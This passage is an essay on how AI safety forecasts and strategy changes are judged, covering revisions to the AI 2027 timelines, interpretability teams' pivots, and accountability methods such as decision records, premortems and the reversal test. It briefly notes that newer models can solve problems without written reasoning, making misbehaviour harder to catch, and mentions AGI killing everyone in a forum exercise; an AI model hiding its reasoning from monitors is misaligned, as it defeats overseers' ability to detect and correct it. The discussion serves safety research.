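Shocks that could delay AI are one reason why the median forecast can be later than the mode. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, which the AI Futures Project wrote soon after AI 2027 was published, gives a hypothetical example with a 30 per cent chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. A story about the most likely future leaves out all three, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

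In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the group wrote down what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as timing. They then had to fill in details that they knew were individually improbable. He remembered a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent for the exact goals that the AIs in the story adopt.

Readers had some excuse for taking 2027 as the central forecast. The authors mentioned their longer medians on the front page, but in a footnote that one critic called very small and easy to miss. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 from late 2022, and he moved it to 2028 only two months before publication. Lifland's was 2031, so a reader who took the title as the median was about one year too early for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland.

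### Later dates and worse headlines

Both men then moved their dates back. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, lists their median forecasts for AGI. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| **April 2025** | 2028 | 2031 |
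| **July–August 2025** | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| **November 2025** | 2030 | 2035 |
| **January 2026** | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's change in July partly reflected corrections to the group's model after titotal found mistakes in it. In November, Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. The authors added a note to the scenario's front page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year.

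News outlets treated the later dates as a retreat. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". A headline in Inc., a business magazine, began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027".

The AI Futures Project replied that the authors had never been confident about 2027. It also accused several outlets of comparing different quantities. It said The Washington Post had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. If each date is taken as the middle of the stated year, that comparison makes his forecast appear to have moved by almost three and a half years, when his median had moved by about two and a half. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date on the group's website that was calculated from Lifland's assumptions. The group admitted that these comparisons were "tricky", because it hadn't displayed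 its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

The revision was still large, adding two and a half years in nine months. Journalists could fairly report that Kokotajlo now expected AGI later, but not yet that the forecast had failed, since 2027 was a year away.

Lifland conceded more in an exchange with another critic, who feared that in 2028 the public would take AI alignment about as seriously as people in 2013 took the 2012 apocalypse. Lifland called the concern very reasonable. He said the group probably should have made its uncertainty clearer in the first release, or taken the time to rewrite the story with later dates once Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. But he also thought it was hard to tell readers both that a forecast was among the best available and that it rested on a lot of guesswork.

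The critic answered that more disclaimers wouldn't have helped, because the statistics, citations and long research supplements made the whole work look more certain than it was. This seems right to me, because even with a disclaimer, readers would have to keep dozens of other futures in mind while reading one in detail, and most will remember the one they read. Another commenter similarly argued that most people treat a 10 per cent chance of disaster as either nothing to worry about or a certainty.

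### How opinion moved again in 2026

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid 2029.

Forecasts made that winter soon began to look too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited predictions she had made less than two months earlier. She had expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. At the time, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and now employs her, had measured five hours for the best model. It then estimated about 12 hours for a model released two and a half months after that one.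 The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 5 to 66 hours, but Cotra concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

By August, the group that wrote the scenario estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists what they got wrong. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together, but this did not appear to have happened. Their biggest numerical error was about public concern, which had not risen in the survey they had chosen. They had also underestimated revenue. As Todd noted in October, they expected the largest AI company to have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd counted the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he examined.

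Other evidence had seemed to show that forecasters were too bullish. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they had overestimated progress, but argued that forecasters shouldn't change their views much because of it. This advice proved sound, since anyone who had sharply lengthened their timelines because of 2025 would have had to shorten them again within months.

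In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large contribution by that date had been below 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's model. The group now gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which put the year in the title near the middle of their forecasts again.

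Lifland's judgments show how quickly an assessment of a forecast can become outdated. His 2025 forecast had put superhuman coding in 2030, while the group's model had put it in late 2028. In August, he was glad he had chosen the later date, which he thought looked more accurate. Three months later, he expected AI to surpass the best human *researchers* in 2027.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, was annoyed with people who had only just shortened their timelines, and told them they "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". He also worried that some were overreacting, and he still thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was less likely than not.

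*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that people were updating too quickly on a METR report that measured how far AI speeds up AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate this research but doubt that it will then soon surpass experts in every other field, partly because data from those fields may be hard to collect. The METR report gave them no reason to drop that doubt.

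Within eleven months, observers treated the same forecast first as an embarrassment and then as nearly right, though the year it concerned had not begun. Neither verdict is final, because observers will call the forecast an embarrassment again if 2027 ends without AGI.

Two sceptics had avoided this problem by betting. Diego Basch staked $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the superhuman coding milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that the scenario would prove less accurate than one Kokotajlo had written years before. The judges will decide as of April 2028, and Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong. That is a good bet only for someone who thinks the newer scenario has less than a one in nine chance of being as accurate as the old one, which is a much more specific claim than that the authors were crying wolf.

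### An interpretability team changes course

The second case concerns an abandoned research aim. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations inside a neural network, much as a programmer might turn a finished program back into readable source code. If it worked completely, developers could inspect an AI for dangerous goals without trusting its behaviour. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, the leader of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

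On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year the DeepMind team had given up ambitious reverse engineering as its main aim. The team would instead choose problems that mattered directly for making AGI go well and that suited its skills, and it would measure progress with "proxy tasks", experiments on today's models that stand in for the real problem. It urged other researchers who shared its goals to do the same.

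Much of the evidence came from the team's own disappointing results. It had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to an understandable concept. Earlier in 2025, the team had reported negative results from using these features on practical tasks, and had made the method a lower priority. For example, simpler classifiers trained directly on the model's activity were better at detecting harmful requests. Before the announcement, Nanda had told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

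Like MIRI, the team changed course mainly because it was disappointed with a method. Its interest in what would help before AGI arrives also shaped what it chose next.

One long-standing critic of the field thanked Nanda for the announcement and added, "Most people pivot quietly." In the same comment, the critic called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and said the community should reflect on its "genius worship". The critic was later surprised at how many readers disagreed.

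Calling something "foreseeable" after the event may reflect hindsight, but this critic had some evidence of earlier doubts. By their own account, they left interpretability out of a list of important safety problems in 2021 because of these doubts. That answers the charge of hindsight, but it doesn't establish that the research was a mistake, because research that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth trying.

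Others thought the team was giving up too soon. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. If they had considered only plans that would pay off within ten years, they might never have started. But the same argument could be used to defend any unfinished programme, including those that lead nowhere.

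*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the new, pragmatic approach by its own standards. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, but the pragmatic approach compares the results with those of "black-box" methods, which use only what the model writes. The paper argues that the projects that continue will be the ones that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model better.

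Later events don't clearly support either side. In autumn 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported that individual neurons in language models are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises the work, reporting that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its error by only 2.9 per cent, and that most neurons had a single identifiable function. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs. If it does, the ambitious aim may have been closer than it looked in 2025.

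Yet Anthropic's team, whose main aim had been to understand neural networks fully, has moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December 2026 that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write. Companies therefore need ways to inspect a model's internal activity even if they can't yet explain all of it. This reason for wanting quick results would hold even if Goodfire is right about neurons.

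Little in the public record suggests that the DeepMind team was punished for its openness. Nanda gave a talk on the change the day after the announcement, and *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents the change as a lesson for other researchers. LessWrong readers voted the announcement up to a score of 151. The harshest critic thanked Nanda before criticizing the community's earlier enthusiasm. But Nanda was already one of the best-known people in his field and Google funded his team, so a small charity making the same admission to its donors would be taking a larger risk.

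### What the field regretted in 2026

Two retrospectives from 2026 cover more than a single team. *Have we already lost?* reviews AI safety plans that failed. The other is *What just happened?*, a series of posts by Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher. He mainly faults the field for things it did, such as helping AI companies advance, and says less about its delays.

A review of plans can include only plans that somebody made. Reviewers will therefore find more bad actions than missed ones unless they deliberately look for missed ones.

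Ngo's emphasis may also be correct. Helping a company build more powerful AI could do more harm than starting a research programme two years late. It also leaves everyone else with less time, so part of the harm would be that some good projects come too late. Such help also differs from a premature pivot, because someone who regrets it may think the field chose the wrong direction, regardless of timing.

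In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) says she thinks people around her worry too much about the harm of acting. She describes a "sophisticated and worldly position" that is very concerned about regulating AI too much or in the wrong way. She considers those dangers tiny compared with the danger of regulating it too little, and likens her peers to somebody on fire who objects to being put out in case they can never get warm again. In the threshold model's terms, she thinks *L* is vastly greater than *E* and her peers behave as if the two were close. This is one person's impression, from notes she says she wrote very quickly, but it describes people who fear harmful action more than harmful delay.

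### More criticism, or only earlier criticism?

Forecasts can be compared more fairly than changes of strategy, because people who predict slow progress and people who predict fast progress both give a number. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, though nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote in October.

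Newspapers were reporting a retreat from *AI 2027* about nine months after its publication, even though its forecast could not finally fail until its date had passed, 33 months after publication. A slow forecast can be proved wrong on any day before its date if the event happens early, so one would expect critics to often find slow forecasters wrong first.

Journalists could compare each new date with 2027 because the authors kept publishing their revisions, so the group's openness produced much of the evidence against it. The scenario also had five named authors and a frightening story, while nobody in particular is responsible for the median answer of a thousand researchers. The most detailed criticism of slow forecasts came from forecasters such as Cotra and Todd, who were examining their own forecasts.

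Critics who say a change came too late can be just as exact when they have a written record to cite. Open Philanthropy's spending figures made its slow expansion easy to measure, and the interpretability critic could cite a publication from 2021. Early movers may attract more criticism mainly because announcing a change or a prediction creates such a record.

These cases therefore give some support to the view that early moves attract criticism sooner, but they don't show that people judge early moves more harshly. The press, a funder's grantees and the readers of a research forum differ in what they know and want, so we can infer little from the tone of a headline about how the same journalists would have treated a missed opportunity.

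Three cases would prove little even if they agreed. If early and late moves were equally likely to draw the heavier criticism, all three cases would agree by chance a quarter of the time. They are also famous cases, not a random sample.

Unannounced changes of strategy distort the record further. Suppose 100 organisations move too early and 100 too late, and outsiders find out about 50 of the early moves but only 10 of the late ones. If critics attack 40 per cent of the known mistakes of each kind, they will attack 20 early moves and 4 late ones. Someone counting the attacks would wrongly conclude that critics are five times as hard on early moves.

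The same gap makes it hard to learn whether teams benefit from being open about changing strategy. Teams that expect a hostile reception have the most reason to say nothing, so the announcements we can study come disproportionately from people who expected to be forgiven. It is also hard to check whether most people change course without saying so, because when they succeed, the project looks from outside as if it ended on schedule.

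## How can a change of strategy be judged on what was known at the time?

A foundation that changes strategy because it expects powerful AI soon may not learn for years whether it moved too early. Its donors can't wait that long to form an opinion, and once they know the outcome, it will bias their view of what the foundation should have known. They could instead use *process accountability*, which means asking the foundation to justify how it reached its decision. Psychologists have spent decades comparing this with outcome accountability, where only results count, and have not found that either is always better.

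### When does having to answer for a decision improve it?

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that accountability makes people think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. They must also be under no pressure to defend anything they have already said or done. Tetlock said that most other forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

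People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift towards its opinion. *Do the Right Thing* found in a simulated meeting that advertising staff who had to justify their decisions could give more weight to information their colleagues found acceptable than to the most accurate information. People who have already committed to a decision put their effort into explaining why they were right. A foundation questioned by its main donor after announcing a change of strategy is in both situations. It would probably learn more if a panel of people with different AI timelines questioned it before it decided.

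*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. Process accountability made people less likely to keep investing in a failing course, improved their probability estimates and led them to search more thoroughly for information. But participants usually did not know which procedures the experimenters would approve of, so they had to think of a defence that would satisfy anybody. In a real organisation, employees often know which procedures their managers like and can simply follow them.

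### A ten-month test

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested both kinds of accountability on a longer and less predictable task. They randomly assigned 1,850 people in a geopolitical forecasting tournament to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams. Participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and revise their answers until the result was known.

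Everyone first received 90 minutes of training in good forecasting practice, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues then scored the outcome group only on accuracy. They scored the process group half on other forecasters' ratings of its members' written reasoning and half on habits that had accompanied accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often. The hybrid group's score gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

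The Brier score measured accuracy by adding up the squared differences between the probabilities someone gave and what happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of a member's reasoning that led the reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| **Hybrid** | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| **Process** | 0.330 | 10.6% |

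On a yes-or-no question, giving the right answer a 63 per cent chance scores about 0.277, and giving it 59 per cent scores about 0.330. The outcome group's advantage was therefore modest, and it was barely significant when Chang and colleagues compared individual forecasters instead of group averages. But the advantage grew during the tournament. The process group wrote more persuasive explanations, but readers who updated their forecasts became more accurate 85 per cent of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to.

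A separate group that was not accountable to anyone scored only 0.411. Its members were not randomly assigned, so this comparison is weaker evidence that accountability itself helped.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments, including part of this tournament, and found no overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability did better on complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and process accountability did better on simple ones, by 0.96. However, results varied greatly even among tasks of similar complexity, and the complexity ratings are debatable, since the reviewers gave their lowest rating to thinking up ideas for product development.

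Outcome accountability may not improve the choice of an AI safety strategy, even though that choice is complex. The tournament's forecasters learned the answers to about three of their questions a month, while a foundation that changes strategy because of short timelines gets one answer, perhaps ten years later. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback.

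### Ticking boxes and choosing easy targets

The main objection to process accountability is that people learn to satisfy the procedure without thinking any better. Tetlock and Mellers warn of "Potemkin-village" displays of rigour that mainly serve to deflect awkward questions. After its director had made up their mind, a foundation could still commission an outside review, hold a workshop and list five objections in a memo.

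The tournament partly supports this objection. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate. But the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. Rewarding people for practices that good forecasters happen to use may not make them more accurate.

People can also manipulate outcome measures. Tetlock and Mellers cite the food company Heinz, where division managers earned bonuses only if profits rose from the year before. The managers kept profits rising by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services, at a cost to the company. A foundation judged on its forecasts could likewise fill its record with easy predictions.

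Even honest forecasts can be hard to score. Tetlock and Mellers imagine an expert who thought in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years, but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so the expert was wrong about the first five years but much closer to the truth than most experts of the time. A funder that prepared for AI in 2035 could be in a similar position if AI arrived in 2031. Whether its pivot came too late would depend on what it had done by then.

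Judging people on both process and outcomes seems the most sensible choice for AI safety, since the tournament forecasters judged this way were individually about as accurate as those judged only on outcomes and almost as persuasive as those judged on process. Donors could judge a change of strategy by the reasoning behind it and use shorter-term predictions to check whether that reasoning tends to be reliable.

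### Writing down the decision and what would change it

Experiments have given mixed support to two ways of judging a change of strategy on what was known at the time: considering the opposite and imagining failure in advance. Support for decision records comes mostly from argument, and only argument supports advance triggers, dated reviews of decisions to keep a strategy, follow-up of rejected grants and the reversal test.

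A decision record is a dated note of what a leader believed when making a choice. For a pivot, it should state the probability of short timelines, the estimated losses from moving too early and too late, and the threshold those losses imply. It should also give the main reasons and the best objection. Suppose a foundation records a probability of 20 per cent and a threshold of 9 per cent. If AI progress then stalls, critics can't claim that the foundation was certain AI would arrive soon, but they can still argue that 20 per cent was too high on the evidence of the time, or that the foundation exaggerated how much it could achieve.

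The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on an essay about hindsight bias, wrote that the "obvious solution" is to record forecasts in advance. A written forecast prevents people from misremembering what they predicted, but it doesn't prevent readers from thinking that the right forecast was obvious. The foundation should therefore also ask a few outsiders to assess its reasoning before anyone knows the outcome, which would show how the decision looked without hindsight.

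Recorded probabilities also let an organisation check whether it is overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. The paper adds that most national security bureaucracies don't systematically gather the data needed to find such biases. But feedback doesn't always cure overconfidence. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players, who on average thought they were 89 rating points better than their results showed. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 89 points above an opponent would be expected to score about 63 points in 100 games.

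People may also be less frank if they expect others to read what they write. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) used exercises in government in which people imagined a strategy failing, but kept no written record, partly because a leak could undermine support for the strategy. A foundation could reduce this problem by leaving its record with a trusted outsider who would publish it after, say, five years. It would still need to decide beforehand what to leave out to protect staff and grantees. Otherwise, it could later remove whatever was embarrassing.

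An advance trigger is an observation that an organisation agrees will make it pivot. Suppose a foundation puts the chance of short timelines at 5 per cent, below its threshold of 9 per cent. It considers using as a trigger an AI system completing a particular research project by the end of next year. It thinks this has a 60 per cent chance of happening if timelines are short and a 30 per cent chance if they are long. By Bayes' rule, if the system succeeds, the probability of short timelines rises to

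(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 9.5%,

which is just enough to justify pivoting. If no system succeeds, the probability falls to about 2.9 per cent. Working out both figures beforehand makes it harder to explain away a success or to treat a failure as irrelevant.

A trigger needs precise wording because some measurements of AI, such as METR's estimates of the length of software tasks a model can complete, are uncertain. A trigger set at 24-hour tasks would have to specify whether just the central estimate or the whole uncertainty range must exceed 24 hours. Important evidence may also take a form that nobody listed in advance. It is therefore safer for a trigger to create a strong presumption in favour of pivoting than to move the money automatically.

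Sceptics and people with short timelines could choose the triggers together. Tetlock and Mellers recommend that political opponents agree on how to measure the performance of intelligence agencies, so that critics don't blame the agencies first for one error and then for the opposite one. Agreement would be harder to reach in AI strategy, because the two sides often disagree about which evidence matters. But a written record of their disagreement would at least show later readers what each side expected.

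### Imagining the other outcome

Considering the opposite means explaining how events could have turned out differently. Ness Labs quotes the psychologist Hal Arkes on a study in which neuropsychologists who knew the correct diagnosis estimated how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Those who first explained how each alternative diagnosis might have been right showed 71 per cent less hindsight bias. But in the flood experiment, advising jurors to imagine other outcomes barely changed their verdicts. Perhaps it helped the neuropsychologists that they had to give actual explanations.

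The method has limits. *"Consider-the-Opposite" Debiasing to Improve Self-Assessment Accuracy in Anesthesiology Trainees* found that it did not make trainee doctors' ratings of their own technical skills more accurate. Asking for too many alternatives can backfire, because people who struggle to think of them may conclude that no good ones exist. One or two detailed alternatives should be enough. Someone who thinks a pivot was obviously premature could write a page on how AI might have arrived early, based on the evidence available at the time. A critic of a late pivot could do the same for how progress might have stalled.

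A *premortem* applies the same idea before a decision. The leader tells a team to imagine that its plan has failed badly, each member writes down possible reasons, and the team uses the list to improve the plan. A 1989 study found that people who imagined an event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it, but nobody assessed whether the reasons were good. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, people often miscite the study as showing that the method makes them 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

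Later experiments tested the method more directly. In one that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. In another, 101 experienced managers and engineers looked for risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Premortem teams found more risks that expert judges rated both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. *Improving Planning*, a thesis, reports that 52 army cadets working in teams made fewer errors when they used premortems. But among 72 people working alone, it found no significant difference between a premortem and imagining the worst case.

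Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports less encouraging findings from four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced participants' confidence but made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as the weather or bad luck. Participants were no more likely to act to improve their results. A foundation's staff might write that "AI progress surprised everyone", which would give the foundation nothing to change. The leader could ask for at least one reason for the failure that the foundation could have acted on.

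A premortem on a proposed pivot could also add to the bias towards staying, because it would produce a vivid list of ways the pivot might fail and no matching list for the current strategy. The obvious remedy is to hold two premortems, one in which the foundation pivots and AI takes decades, and another in which it stays and AI arrives within three years.

Members of an online forum once tried an exercise like the second. They imagined that GPT-8 had arrived in 2026 and that AGI had killed everyone within three years of the discussion, then named the biggest and most obvious mistakes that they and their community had made. Three people described failures to act, which usually leave no record. One said they hadn't moved into interpretability research fast enough, another regretted not campaigning with full force for a global moratorium on AGI, and the person who posed the question thought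 they should have given AI safety far more than a tenth of their working time.

The exercise produced a list of possible regrets but couldn't show which were right. Another participant objected that if AI could kill everyone within three years, no feasible amount of interpretability research would help, and that people should instead try to limit the damage early systems could do. The imagined date also determined what kind of mistake participants thought of. If asked to imagine 2045 without AGI, they would probably have named hasty career changes and abandoned projects.

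### Reviewing decisions to stay

A foundation that never pivots may never produce a decision record, because it never explicitly decides to keep its strategy. It can correct this by reviewing its strategy on dates set in advance, perhaps every six months, and recording why it stayed. The record should name the best pivot it rejected and give the probability at which the foundation would have chosen that pivot. A foundation that reviews its strategy only after dramatic news will rarely examine a long quiet period in which it should have acted.

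Rejected grant applications are another source of evidence about inaction. A foundation could take 30 applications it narrowly rejected and 30 it narrowly accepted, then find out two years later what became of each. If the rejected projects that got funding elsewhere did as well as the accepted ones, the foundation's standard may have been too strict. But other funders probably chose the best of the rejected projects, which would make the rejected projects as a whole look better than they were. Nobody can observe what a project that was never funded would have achieved, though its applicants can say what they did instead.

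*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to notice when people prefer something only because it already exists. It cites a survey of Californian electricity customers. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their service and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

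Under the reversal test, people who think that increasing some quantity would be bad should consider whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they think it would, they need to explain why the current level is better than the levels on either side. Suppose a foundation spends 20 per cent of its budget on work for short timelines and refuses to raise this to 30 per cent. If it also refuses to cut it to 10 per cent, it should explain why 20 per cent is right.

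There may be a good explanation. The foundation might have adjusted the share every year in response to evidence, or the disruption of a change might outweigh its benefits. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which may be sensible not to adopt metric units even though the metric system is better. Uncertainty alone is not a good reason to avoid a change, because the change could also turn out better than expected.

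Bostrom and Ord add a second test to account for the disruption that a change causes. They imagine that a poison in the water supply lowers everyone's intelligence and a permanent gene therapy restores it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make people more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. If so, the higher level was worth having from the start, even allowing for the disruption.

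A foundation that spends 20 per cent of its budget on short-timelines work could imagine another funder leaving AI safety, so that it had to spend 30 per cent to keep the field's total amount of this work the same. If the foundation would not want to go back to 20 per cent when the other funder returned, it apparently thinks the field should do more of this work than it does now. But it might only want to avoid cancelling the new grants, which is a separate reason.

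Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed. They themselves accept that it gives a less definite answer for large changes, and a pivot is usually large. For a complete change of strategy, the foundation may do better to ask the simpler question of whether it would choose its present course if it were not already following it. This leaves out the disadvantages of the switch itself, so the foundation has to consider those too before deciding.

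### Twenty pivots and one future

Even when a foundation keeps good records, people will want to know whether its probabilities are accurate. Suppose it changes strategy 20 times on unrelated matters, each time because it sees a 20 per cent chance of a development that would make the change worthwhile. If its estimates are right, about four of those developments should occur. The chance that none does is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent, so if none occurred, that would be strong evidence that the foundation had overestimated the probabilities.

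The calculation is different if all 20 depend on the same AI timelines, because there is then an 80 per cent chance that none is warranted and a 20 per cent chance that all are. The table compares the two cases for an observer who initially thinks the true chance was equally likely to be 20 per cent or 5 per cent.

| | 20 unrelated pivots | 20 pivots that depend on the same timelines |
|---|---|---|
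| **Chance that none is warranted if the true chance is 20%** | 1.2% | 80% |
| **Chance that none is warranted if the true chance is 5%** | 36% | 95% |
| **Observer's belief in the 20% estimate after none is warranted** | 3% | 46% |

The observer should almost abandon the 20 per cent estimate after 20 unrelated failures, but should hardly change their mind if the failures share a cause, because they then amount to only one outcome. Likewise, if timelines turn out to be short and all 20 pivots therefore prove warranted, the observer's confidence in the 20 per cent estimate should rise only to 80 per cent, as it would after a single warranted pivot.

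Real pivots would usually fall in between. If the outcomes of any two pivots have a correlation of ρ, then *n* pivots give roughly as much information about the success rate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Twenty pivots are then equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and about 6.9 if it is 0.1.

A foundation can give observers more evidence by recording predictions that don't all depend on when powerful AI arrives. Its case for a pivot might assume that it can hire five researchers within a year, that officials will read their work, and that staff from the old programme will find other jobs. Reviewers could check these claims long before they know whether the foundation's AI timelines were right. But a foundation that predicts recruitment well may still be bad at estimating when powerful AI will arrive, and its record will contain very few independent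 tests of those estimates.
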